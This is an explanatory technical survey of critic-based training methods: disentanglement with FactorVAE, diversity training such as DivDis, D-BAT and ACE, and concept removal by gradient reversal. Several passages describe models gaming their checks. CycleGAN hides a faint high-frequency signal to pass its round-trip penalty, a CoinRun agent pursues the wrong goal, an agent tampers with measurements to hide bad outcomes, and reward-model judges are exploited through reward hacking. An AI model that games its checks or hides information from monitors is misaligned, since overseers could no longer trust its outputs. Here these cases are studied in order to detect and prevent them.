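Matching a prior with independent units makes the units of the code independent, but it also fixes each unit's distribution. A critic can target independence alone by comparing the codes with shuffled versions of them. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) bases FactorVAE on this idea.

The shuffling works on a batch of codes, one unit at a time. Suppose the batch contains 00, 11, 11 and 00. Leaving the first unit in place and permuting the second across the batch might give 01, 11, 10 and 00. Each unit still has two zeros and two ones, but the link between them has gone, and codes appear that the encoder never produced. For the earlier code, whose units agree 90% of the time, an ideal critic that estimates the probability D that a code is real would give these outputs:

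| Code | Frequency among real codes | Frequency after shuffling | D | log₂ of D/(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −2.32 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −2.32 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Averaging the last column over real codes gives 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bit. This is the total correlation, the divergence of the code's distribution from the product of its units' separate distributions. It is zero only when all the units are independent. With two units it equals their mutual information, so it matches the result for a bit that agrees with a concept 90% of the time.

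FactorVAE minimises

reconstruction error + the VAE's divergence from the prior + γ × total correlation,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty and the critic supplies the estimate of the last term. Its non-adversarial rival, β-VAE, simply multiplies the VAE's divergence by a number β greater than 1. Averaged over the data, that divergence is the sum of two quantities: the mutual information between input and code, and the divergence of the overall code distribution from the prior. A large β therefore also removes information that the decoder needs, and reconstructions get worse.

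Kim and Mnih compared the two on images of simple shapes of known position, size and orientation. Their metric fixes one factor, varies the others at random, and finds the code unit that changes least relative to its usual spread. A majority vote assigns each unit to a factor, and the score is how often this assignment identifies the fixed factor. An older metric had given a perfect score to a model that ignored orientation.

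At a reconstruction error of about 45, FactorVAE's best average score over ten runs was about 0.82, compared with 0.73 for β-VAE. On a set of three-dimensional scenes, the best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE's reconstruction error was slightly lower (3,515 versus 3,570). Neither method reliably isolated an object's shape.

Training was stable with ten-unit codes and batches of 64. Kim and Mnih attribute this to the low dimension of the codes and the overlap between real and shuffled codes, conditions that GANs for images usually lack. The critic consistently underestimated the total correlation, but the true value still fell during training. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives an exact formula for the total correlation of Gaussian codes, so a builder can test a critic on artificial codes whose total correlation is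 known. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) later applied the same critic to discrete codes.

A low total correlation is meaningful only alongside the reconstruction error, because a code that ignores its input can have a total correlation of zero.

### Why independence does not identify the factors

Even a factorial code with perfect reconstruction can mix the factors. Suppose every image shows a red or blue object on the left or right, with all four combinations equally common. Let the first code unit record the side, and let the second be 1 only for red objects on the left and blue objects on the right. The units are independent fair bits, and together they determine the image. A critic cannot distinguish these codes from shuffled ones, yet the second unit represents neither side nor colour.

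In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new unit depend on every factor. Rotating a round two-dimensional Gaussian by 45 degrees is a simple example. The original and transformed factors can produce exactly the same images, so a method cannot identify the real factors from any amount of unlabelled data without further assumptions about the data and the model.

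They then trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven datasets, with 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They also found no way to recognise the good runs without labels. Settings selected on one dataset beat or matched a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time, even under the same metric. Higher scores did not reliably reduce the number of examples a later classifier needed.

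FactorVAE's critic takes randomly sampled codes as input, but researchers normally use the mean that the encoder outputs for each image. The study also found that as the penalties grew stronger, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell while that of the means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose fixed penalty acts directly on the covariance of the means. A critic should therefore receive the version of the code that people will later use.

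The replies accept the theorem and look for assumptions that real data might satisfy. *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (Horan, Richardson and Weiss, 2021) proved that disentanglement is possible if the factors are not Gaussian and a small change in the factors changes the image by an equal distance. The second assumption can hold after rescaling each factor. On realistic cat images that varied in pose and fur colour, the units of the paper's method had an average correlation of 0.97 with the true factors, compared with 0.39 for a recent autoencoder. The method also succeeded on seven other image sets, though each had only two factors, which an image generator had supplied.

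Extra data can replace geometric assumptions. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves that pairs of observations that share some factors can make the factors identifiable. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) relies on how each factor acts on the data rather than on the factors' distribution. *Disentangling Disentanglement* (2024) explains why ordinary VAEs often separate factors anyway. Their encoders are designed to add independent noise to each unit, which builds in a helpful assumption by encouraging different units to change the output in nearly perpendicular directions.

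No general solution has followed. *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) still lists extra information or structural constraints as requirements for recovering nonlinear factors. It proposes a local definition of disentanglement around each data point, but tests it only where the true factors were known.

### A hidden signal in CycleGAN

Networks can also meet their objectives in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matched pairs. One generator turns photographs into maps, another turns maps into photographs, and a critic for each kind scores how real the results look. Training also penalizes differences between a photograph and the version produced by translating it into a map and back. The designers hoped this would force the map to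 show what was in the photograph.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. When it converted a photograph to a map and back, it reproduced details that the map did not visibly contain. In one case, it perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed solid grey there. Boosting the map's contrast revealed faint, fine-grained variation that a real map lacked.

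Chu and colleagues added noise to the maps to test whether this variation carried the missing details. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any stronger noise did. Smoothly varying noise had little effect, but JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Most of the information was therefore in a weak, high-frequency signal rather than in the visible streets and buildings.

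This is a clear case of gaming the critic. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without a hidden signal cannot contain enough information to rebuild the photograph. The hidden signal let the generators satisfy the round-trip penalty while the maps still looked real. An ideal critic would have detected the signal, because real maps had no such signal, but the trained critic did not prevent it. The second generator also became more sensitive to faint signals during training. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, which would remove the need to hide it.

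### Interpretable features in language models

Work on interpretable features in language models mostly does without critics. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, which takes a model's internal activations as input. Its code has far more units than the input, but only a few are active at once. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × a sparsity penalty,

where the penalty is usually a fixed formula such as the sum of the units' activations. Some versions instead keep only the largest few activations, or add a penalty on units that represent similar directions. None of the six variants that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare in *C2R* uses a trained critic.

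Full independence would also be a poor goal for many of these features. A feature for algebra should be active only when a feature for mathematics is, but an independence critic would penalise that dependence. Kim and Mnih acknowledged that their definition of disentanglement leaves out correlated and hierarchical factors.

Fixed penalties have their own problems. In feature absorption, a unit for "starts with S" stays inactive on the word "short" because a more specific unit has taken over its role. Jin and colleagues show that common sparsity penalties favour absorption. If the general feature has strength 3 and the word's remaining content has strength 4 in a perpendicular direction, two separate units incur a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7, but one unit pointing along the combined direction incurs only √(3² + 4²) = 5. They propose another fixed penalty, computed across a batch of examples, that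 provably discourages absorption under a condition that held for 88.1% of the affected pairs they examined.

Other recent methods aim for something closer to independence, again without a critic. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies independent component analysis, which looks for the directions along which activations are least Gaussian. On three language models, these directions were competitive with public sparse autoencoders when a classifier could use only a few features, and better for targeted edits that changed a small or moderate number of features. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) uses one fixed term to keep units from going dead and another to keep them from duplicating each other, much as the variance and the prediction error do in predictability minimization.

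One exception is *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026), which looks for a single direction related to hallucination in models that process images and text. A classifier predicts a hallucination-related label from the part of the representation along that direction. A critic is trained to predict the same label from the rest of the representation, and gradient reversal adjusts the direction until the critic does poorly. The labels specify what the direction should represent, so the method does not rely on independence to find it.

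## Training predictors or policies to differ from one another

When two features agree on every training example, a network can learn either one, and its accuracy on those examples will not show which. If every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can score perfectly by recognising either the animals or the backgrounds. More pictures of the same kind would fit both strategies, so telling them apart requires a different kind of picture, such as a cow in the desert. Such a problem is underspecified, meaning that several functions fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data.

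When two features both predict the label, a network tends to learn the simpler one. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung had already been treated with a chest drain. A classifier that learns to detect the drain does worse on untreated patients. Training several networks from different random starts rarely helps, because they tend to learn the same simple feature. Designers therefore add a diversity term that penalises the networks for being alike, hoping that one will use the intended feature. They also apply such terms to groups of critics used to remove a concept, and to models that generate music.

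### DivDis

The cow and camel example comes from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, which introduced a method called DivDis. One network computes a representation, and several small final layers, called heads, each turn it into a prediction. Training uses labelled examples, plus unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use the classifier. It minimises

classification loss of all heads on the labelled data

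\+ λ₁ × mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the unlabelled data

\+ λ₂ × divergence of each head's label frequencies on the unlabelled data from the expected ones.

DivDis estimates the mutual information between its heads' predictions directly, since a classifier has few possible outputs and a batch of predictions is enough. It therefore has no separate critic, and each head in effect acts as a critic for the others.

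A term that simply rewarded disagreement would favour a head that always gives the opposite answer to another, and two such heads use the same feature. Mutual information avoids this. Suppose the first head predicts "cow" for half of the unlabelled pictures, so its predictions carry one bit. The second head could behave in these ways:

| Second head | Agreement with the first | Shared information | Frequency of "cow" |
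|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 100% | 1 bit | 50% |
| Always the opposite answer | 0% | 1 bit | 50% |
| Independent answers | 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| Always "cow" | 50% | 0 bits | 100% |

The constant head shares no information with the first, so the mutual information term is zero for both it and a useful independent head. The label-frequency term separates them, because if the expected frequencies are equal, it penalizes the constant head by one bit and the independent head by zero.

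To choose a head, DivDis then ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree on them. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels.

In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. In the labelled data, a 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, while the unlabelled data had no such link. Ordinary training classified the vehicles with 50% accuracy, which is chance. DivDis exceeded 75% and needed only one label to pick the right head.

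The DivDis experiments also used a modified version of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, in which the labelled data always showed land birds on land and water birds on water. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary two-network ensemble. Adding the selection step to that ensemble raised its score to only 36.0%, so most of the gain came from the diversity training.

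DivDis also did well on tumour images from a hospital that had supplied no labelled examples. It scored 90.4%, against 68.4% for the domain-adversarial training of Ganin and colleagues and 86.7% for the best of the other methods. It did less well on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, when the misleading feature only partly matched the label. There it scored 55.0% on the worst group, while another method scored 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without them.

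### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a similar method called D-BAT, which trains whole networks one after another. The first network trains normally. The second also fits the labels, but for each unlabelled example it incurs the penalty

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to the first of two classes. The quantity inside the logarithm is the chance that labels drawn independently from the two predictions would differ. If p₁ is 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when p₂ is also 0.9 and 0.20 when p₂ is 0.1. Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training both networks together, but this was unstable. In the final version, the first network stays fixed while the second one trains, so the two cannot circle each other.

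The true labels of the unlabelled examples are unknown, so D-BAT prepares for the worst case by looking for the function that fits the training data but differs most from the first network on those examples. Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simple case with two binary features, such as colour and shape. Suppose the first network uses colour. The training labels determine the second network's answers wherever colour and shape agree. Where they conflict, the second network can disagree with the first only by following shape.

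When the colour of digits always matched their label in training but was random in testing, the better of two D-BAT networks scored 90.2%, compared with 12.3% for ordinary training. On tumour images, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1%. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in several visual styles, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 51.1%, which is within the run-to-run variation.

D-BAT's results depended on the choice of unlabelled data. On the images that joined digits to vehicles, it reached 73.3% with unlabelled cars and trucks, but only 58.0% with other categories, such as frogs and cats.

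### How often the features must conflict

Neither method can work unless the features sometimes conflict in the unlabelled data. If every cow there also stands on grass, an animal predictor and a background predictor give identical answers, and a diversity term penalises exactly the pair the designer wants. The share of conflicting examples matters too. For two balanced classes, with conflicts equally common in both directions, the intended pair looks like this:

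| Share of examples in conflict | Information the pair shares | Share on which the pair agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 10% | 0.53 bit | 90% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0% |

DivDis penalises shared information and so suits data where half the examples conflict, while D-BAT suits data where all of them do, because it penalises agreement on every unlabelled example. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proved this for a two-dimensional problem in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* and confirmed it on the digit and vehicle images. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the share of conflicting examples moved away from each method's best value, and changing the penalty weight or adding predictors did not make up the loss.

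ACE, a newer method introduced in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), requires disagreement on only some of the examples. The designer sets a minimum share of conflicting examples. ACE finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads are already most likely to disagree, up to that share, and trains the heads towards confident opposite answers on only those examples. If the stated minimum is no higher than the true share, the intended pair of heads has the lowest possible loss.

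Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six image and text datasets, varying the share of conflicting examples from 10% to 100%. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when 10% of the examples conflicted, and ACE with a minimum of 50% did best when 50% or more did. DivDis and D-BAT performed best at the shares the table suggests. The researchers used the test labels to match heads to features, so these scores don't reflect how hard it is to select a head.

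The true share is usually unknown, so Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data jumps. This gave a strong signal on artificial datasets and a moderate one on realistic ones, but they used information from the test data to set the threshold for a jump.

### DIAYN and cooperative critics

In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions so as to collect reward. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, trained one policy to produce many different behaviours, called skills, with no task reward at all. At the start of each episode, their method, DIAYN, draws a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy. A critic sees each state s that the policy reaches and estimates the probability q(z|s) of each skill. The policy's reward is

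log q(z|s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With six equally likely skills, the reward is log 6, or about 1.79, when the critic is certain of the right skill, and zero when it can only guess.

DIAYN's policy and critic therefore both raise the same objective, a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states, so DIAYN avoids the opposed updates that caused the Dirac-GAN to circle. Raising this mutual information encourages variety among the skills. DivDis also encourages variety, but by lowering the mutual information between two predictors' outputs.

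DIAYN keeps the distribution over skills, p(z), uniform. An earlier method learned this distribution and soon sampled only a handful of skills, because it sampled the more distinctive ones more often and so trained them more.

A simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many curves, though never in a straight line. Eysenbach and colleagues then took the skill that received the highest reward on a task and trained it further. It learned faster than a policy starting from scratch on all three robots they tested, but this comparison does not count the earlier training without reward.

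### Degenerate diversity

Predictors and policies can satisfy a diversity term without differing in any useful way. In DIAYN, a slight difference in posture would be enough for the critic to identify a skill. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore also reward random actions, which blur small differences and force the skills to become more distinct. This doesn't make the skills more useful, since the critic can identify falling over as easily as running.

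A classifier has an easy shortcut whenever it can tell the labelled and unlabelled data apart, perhaps because they came from different cameras. A second D-BAT network could follow the background on labelled pictures and reverse its answer on unlabelled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the datasets apart is easier than learning a new feature. A DivDis head could instead follow the background on labelled pictures and the brightness on unlabelled ones. If brightness is unrelated to the background and half of the pictures are bright, this minimizes all three terms of the DivDis objective.

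Daniels and colleagues report that heads can disagree based on unrelated features, and suggest penalising differences between the representations of the two datasets. A domain critic like that of Ganin and colleagues could supply this penalty. However, the labelled data contain no cows on sand, so a critic strong enough to erase every difference would also erase the conflicts that diversity training needs.

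Adding more predictors does not solve the problem. Suppose there are four unlabelled examples, and the true label of each is 0. Seven predictors could label them 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111. Any two of these predictors agree on at most half of the examples, yet none gets more than half right. Benoit and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their experiments, going from two to five predictors brought no meaningful gain, and DivDis performed worse with as many as 64.

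Success therefore depends on which features a network learns easily, which varies with its architecture. Benoit and colleagues built two sets of unlabelled data for the same labelled images. With one set, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a standard image network. With the other set, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. The labelled data alone is not enough to choose the better combination.

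### Tests on goals and reward models

An agent's reward can be underspecified in the same way. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when two goals have the same best policies throughout training but diverge elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal.

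The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels, then tested it on new levels with the coin placed at random. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, barely more than the 55.50% for a policy that keeps moving right.

They then applied ACE to images from 50 of the new levels, without rewards. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42%. The original agent had no further training on the new levels, which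 may explain part of the gain over it.

Varied training levels are a simpler remedy where they are available. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also relies on levels that separate the two goals and have a reliable reward. Diversity training is for cases where nobody can supply that reward.

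Daniels and colleagues tried such a case with language models of at most about a billion parameters. The task was to detect when an agent had tampered with measurements to hide a bad outcome, given labelled data in which the measurements were always accurate. On two benchmarks, ACE did better than DivDis but did not beat the best existing detector, which looks for inconsistent measurements left by partial tampering. ACE came within one point of that detector on one benchmark. Because ACE doesn't rely on these inconsistencies, it might still work against an agent that never leaves any.

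Disagreement can also serve as a warning when several reward models judge a language model's answers, but it misses any error that they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores are exactly what they would be for a better answer judged correctly. No calculation on the scores alone can separate the two cases. If J judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation ρ, their mean is as accurate as

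J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5.

In another test, five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than using a single judge did on average. No other way of combining the scores was reliably better. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, and the judges had no diversity training, so the test does not show how much such training could add. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about shared errors, which are likely when every reward model is built from the same base model. Adding more reward models makes their average converge, but the average keeps the shared bias.

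## Removing a concept during training with gradient reversal

Diversity training is meant for cases where nobody has labelled the misleading feature, but when labels exist, a critic can target the feature directly. Suppose a designer wants to classify tweets without using the writer's race. Leaving race out of the inputs is not enough, because spelling and word choice can reveal it. The designer can train a critic to predict race from the network's representation, and use gradient reversal to train the network to make the critic fail.

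### The procedure

Ganin and Lempitsky split the main network into an encoder, which turns an input into a representation, and a task head, which turns the representation into a prediction. The critic reads the same representation and predicts the concept. In their work, the concept was which of two image collections an example came from. Between the encoder and the critic sits a reversal layer with no parameters to train. It passes values forward unchanged, and it multiplies the gradients coming back by −λ. A training step goes as follows:

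1. The encoder computes representations for a batch of examples (128 images in the original work, half from each collection).
2. The task head predicts the task label where one is known, and the critic predicts the concept for every example.
3. The task head's parameters change to lower the task loss, and the critic's parameters change to lower the critic's loss.
4. The encoder's parameters change by −μ × (task gradient − λ × critic gradient), where μ is the learning rate.

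The minus sign inside the bracket is the only difference from ordinary training. With a plus sign, the encoder would learn to make the concept easier for the critic to predict.

Suppose the representation is a single number h, and the critic's score for the concept is 2h. If the concept is present and h = 0.693, the critic gives it probability 0.8. The gradient of the critic's loss with respect to h is −(1 − 0.8) × 2 = −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary descent would raise h by 0.04 and increase the critic's probability. A reversal layer with λ = 0.5 turns the gradient into +0.2, so h falls by 0.02 and the probability drops to about 0.793.

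Ganin and Lempitsky also describe a version without the reversal layer, in which the encoder minimises a second loss with the concept labels swapped. This can give stronger gradients early in training, as the non-saturating loss does for GANs, but it did not significantly improve results in their experiments.

### Choosing λ

Early in training the critic knows little, and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ gradually, using

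λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. They did not tune the schedule. The later paper by Ganin and colleagues adds a detail that is easy to miss: the schedule applies only to the encoder. The critic trains at full strength from the first step, so that it learns as fast as the task head.

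For classifiers that must work on an unlabelled target dataset, Ganin and colleagues chose the final value of λ by reverse validation. They trained a network on the labelled source data and used it to label the target data. They then trained a second network in the opposite direction, from the target data with its predicted labels to the source data, and measured its errors on held-out labelled source examples. On product reviews, this usually selected a λ of about 0.31.

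Reverse validation measures whether the task carries over, not whether the concept has been removed. To check removal, Ganin and colleagues already used a fresh-attacker test, though only a linear one. They trained new linear classifiers to tell the two collections apart on half of the finished representations and tested them on the other half. The collections were harder to tell apart than in an ordinary network's representations.

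### Accuracy below 50%

When there are two groups, a critic that is right 40% of the time is as informative as one that is right 60% of the time, because its answers can be reversed. Gradient reversal still trains the encoder to push the critic below 50%, since the critic's loss rises from 1 bit when it gives the true group a probability of 0.5 to 3.3 bits when it gives it 0.1. The critic then learns the reversed rule, the encoder changes in response, and the cycle can repeat.

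Elazar and Goldberg report leakage as the distance from 50% in either direction. Two of their attackers scored 42.8% on gender and 43.7% on age, which they count as leaks of 7.2 and 6.3 points. An attacker can score below chance if the pattern it learned is reversed in the test data. Exploiting such a leak would require a few labelled test examples to show that the attacker's answers need reversing.

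### What fresh attackers recovered from tweets

Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 experiments remain the clearest demonstration of the problem, though their networks were small by today's standards. The encoder was a 300-unit LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word. The task head, the critic and the attacker each had one hidden layer. One task was to predict a tweet's sentiment, using labels derived from emojis that were then deleted. The other was to predict whether the tweet had mentioned another user.

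The race labels came from an existing collection of 59.2 million tweets, where a model had inferred them from location and wording. They are really labels for dialect, which makes race unusually easy to predict from the text. The gender and age labels came from 436 users whose profiles annotators had checked by hand. Each experiment used at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets, balanced so that guessing gives 50% accuracy on both the task and the concept.

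| Task and concept | Network trained to predict the concept | Attacker, no critic in training | Attacker, critic in training | Task accuracy without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

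Networks pick up demographic information even when the task does not require it and the labels are balanced (third column). Gradient reversal removed over half of the attacker's excess accuracy above 50% in the first row, but only about a sixth of it for gender. The training critic's accuracy was near 50% in every row. The attacker on race did even better, at 59.7%, on a further set of tweets not used in the adversarial training.

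Overfitting does not fully explain why the information survived, because attackers could also recover it from the tweets that the critic had trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% (gender) and 64.3% (race, with the mention task). If the encoder and critic had learned to remove the information from the training tweets only, the attackers should have scored 50%.

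Combining the word vectors of one encoder with the recurrent layer of another showed that the recurrent layer was the main source of the remaining information about the concept. Rare words also contributed, perhaps because each one appeared too seldom in training for the reversed gradient to change its vector much.

### Larger critics, larger λ and several critics

To see whether a stronger critic would work better, Elazar and Goldberg tried critics with 500 to 8,000 hidden units, values of λ from 0.5 to 5, and groups of critics that started from different random parameters. The table shows how far the attacker's accuracy is from 50%, in percentage points. The last column uses unbalanced data, described below.

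| Critic during training | Race | Gender | Age | Race, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 23.5 |
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 10.6 |
| One, best larger size | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 13.8 |
| One, best other λ | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 12.0 |
| Two | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 20.8 |
| Three | 6.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 17.9 |
| Five | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 8.6 |

No setting removed the leak, and no single setting was best in every case. The rows for the best size and the best λ slightly overstate how well the method works, because they pick the lowest of several scores on the same test tweets. Setting λ to 5 gave the best result for age, but it lowered task accuracy to 69.0% and kept the sentiment task from training at all.

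Five critics gave the lowest leak for race and gender. Their reversed gradients add up, so the total pressure on the encoder is similar to λ = 5, but spread over several directions. Training was fragile even with five critics, as the main task stayed at chance for five passes through the data before it began to improve, and with ten critics it never improved. Elazar and Goldberg also tried restarting the critic at intervals, training it before reversing its gradient, adding hidden layers and adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. None of these beat the methods in the table.

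In the unbalanced data, each sentiment class was 80% one group and 20% the other. Most real datasets resemble this case more than the balanced one. Race now helped predict sentiment, and without a critic both the sentiment accuracy (79.5%) and the leak were higher than in the balanced data. The attacker was still trained and tested on balanced data, since otherwise it could have scored well by detecting sentiment alone. Every larger critic did worse than the standard one. Using five critics reduced the attacker's accuracy to 58.6% but also lowered sentiment accuracy by eight points.

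### How much 56% means

If an attacker guesses at random on n balanced and independent test items, its accuracy has a standard error of √(0.25/n). For 10,000 tweets that is 0.5 percentage points, so 56.0% is 12 standard errors above chance, too far for luck to explain. It still demonstrates little information about the concept. By the entropy formula used earlier, 56% accuracy on a balanced concept implies at least 0.01 bit out of a possible 1 bit, and 59.7% implies about 0.03 bit.

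Both figures are lower bounds, and the true amount can be much larger. Suppose the representation reveals race with certainty for 12% of tweets and nothing about the rest. The best attacker then scores 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%, but the representation carries 0.12 bits, over ten times the bound. Elazar and Goldberg found signs of such unevenness when they repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets and were right about 776 (82%). Each attacker used the output of a different encoder, so the 82% does not measure how much any single encoder leaks.

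The standard error also assumes that the test tweets are independent, which is doubtful because 436 people wrote all the tweets used for gender and age. If each writer contributed 100 test tweets and the attacker's successes had a correlation of just 0.05 within a writer, the standard error would rise from 0.5 to 1.2 points. A more serious problem is that an attacker can learn to recognise individual writers and their favourite subjects.

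In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments with a test set containing none of the training writers. After adversarial training, attackers scored 53.7% on gender and 53.5% on age, down from 58.5% and 57.3% in the original experiments but still significantly above chance. On tweets, blogs and reviews from other collections, most scores were close to 50%. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the original attackers had relied on patterns specific to one sample.

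This weakens the case that the leak would bias decisions about new people, but the training critic still missed information that a fresh attacker could find in the same data. On most of the other collections, attackers also failed against encoders trained without a critic, so those tests cannot show whether gradient reversal helped. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the leak was largest and the tweets came from a pool of 2.8 million users.

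A sound test therefore freezes the encoder, trains several kinds of new classifier on representations from one group of people, and tests them on another group. Repeating this with the same kinds of classifier on an encoder trained without a critic shows how much of the concept there was to remove. The standard error should treat the person, rather than the tweet, as the unit.

### Why a critic at chance proves little

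Each encoder step is computed against the critic's current parameters, and the easiest way to fool that critic may leave the concept intact. Suppose a two-number representation puts one group at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and the critic reads the first number. If the encoder moves the groups to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the critic drops to chance, but a fresh attacker that reads the second number is right every time. The training critic would also learn to read the second number if the encoder were held fixed, but the encoder changes again at the next step. Using several critics that read different directions makes this evasion harder, which may be why five did better than one.

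Ganin and Lempitsky assumed an optimally trained critic in their original paper, but gradient reversal takes one critic step per encoder step, which does not ensure that the critic is optimal.

In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) instead define their penalty using the best critic. They use linear critics with a small penalty on the size of their weights, so that each representation has a single best critic. They point out that this alone does not change the encoder's update. At the critic's optimum, a small change in its parameters has no first-order effect on its loss, so the gradient is the same as in ordinary alternating training. The methods differ in practice in whether the critic is at its optimum when the encoder is updated.

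They therefore penalise a different quantity, the squared length of the best critic's weight vector, which should be zero when the representation holds nothing a linear critic can use. They call this choice purely heuristic. An encoder could shrink the weights without removing the concept by making every number in the representation larger, so the method normalises the representation first.

Klochkov and colleagues also show that results depend on where the critic is attached. They trained networks on handwritten digits over stripes whose angle revealed the digit, then tested them on plain digits. With a critic on the last hidden layer, two networks reached up to 98% accuracy. A third network, which narrowed sharply after its middle layers, reached only 84% until they added a critic at its widest layer, which raised accuracy to about 98%. This test measures whether the classifier still depends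 on the stripes, but not whether a newly trained attacker could detect them.

### FADE and its equilibrium theorem

Recent work still has a gap between the current critic and the best one. In *FADE*, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) remove concepts such as a celebrity's face from text-to-image models. Their critic takes finished images as input and estimates whether the prompt named the concept or a neutral substitute. They train the image model to make the critic output "neutral", while a second loss term keeps the model's behaviour on neutral prompts close to the original.

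By their theorem, if the image model reaches a loss of −log 0.5 against the best possible critic, the images carry no information about whether the prompt named the concept. The theorem is correct for such a critic and follows from the same reasoning as the GAN result. But the critic in their experiments is a relatively small network, and training stops once the critic outputs about 0.5 for both kinds of image. Elazar and Goldberg's critic was also near chance while race was still recoverable.

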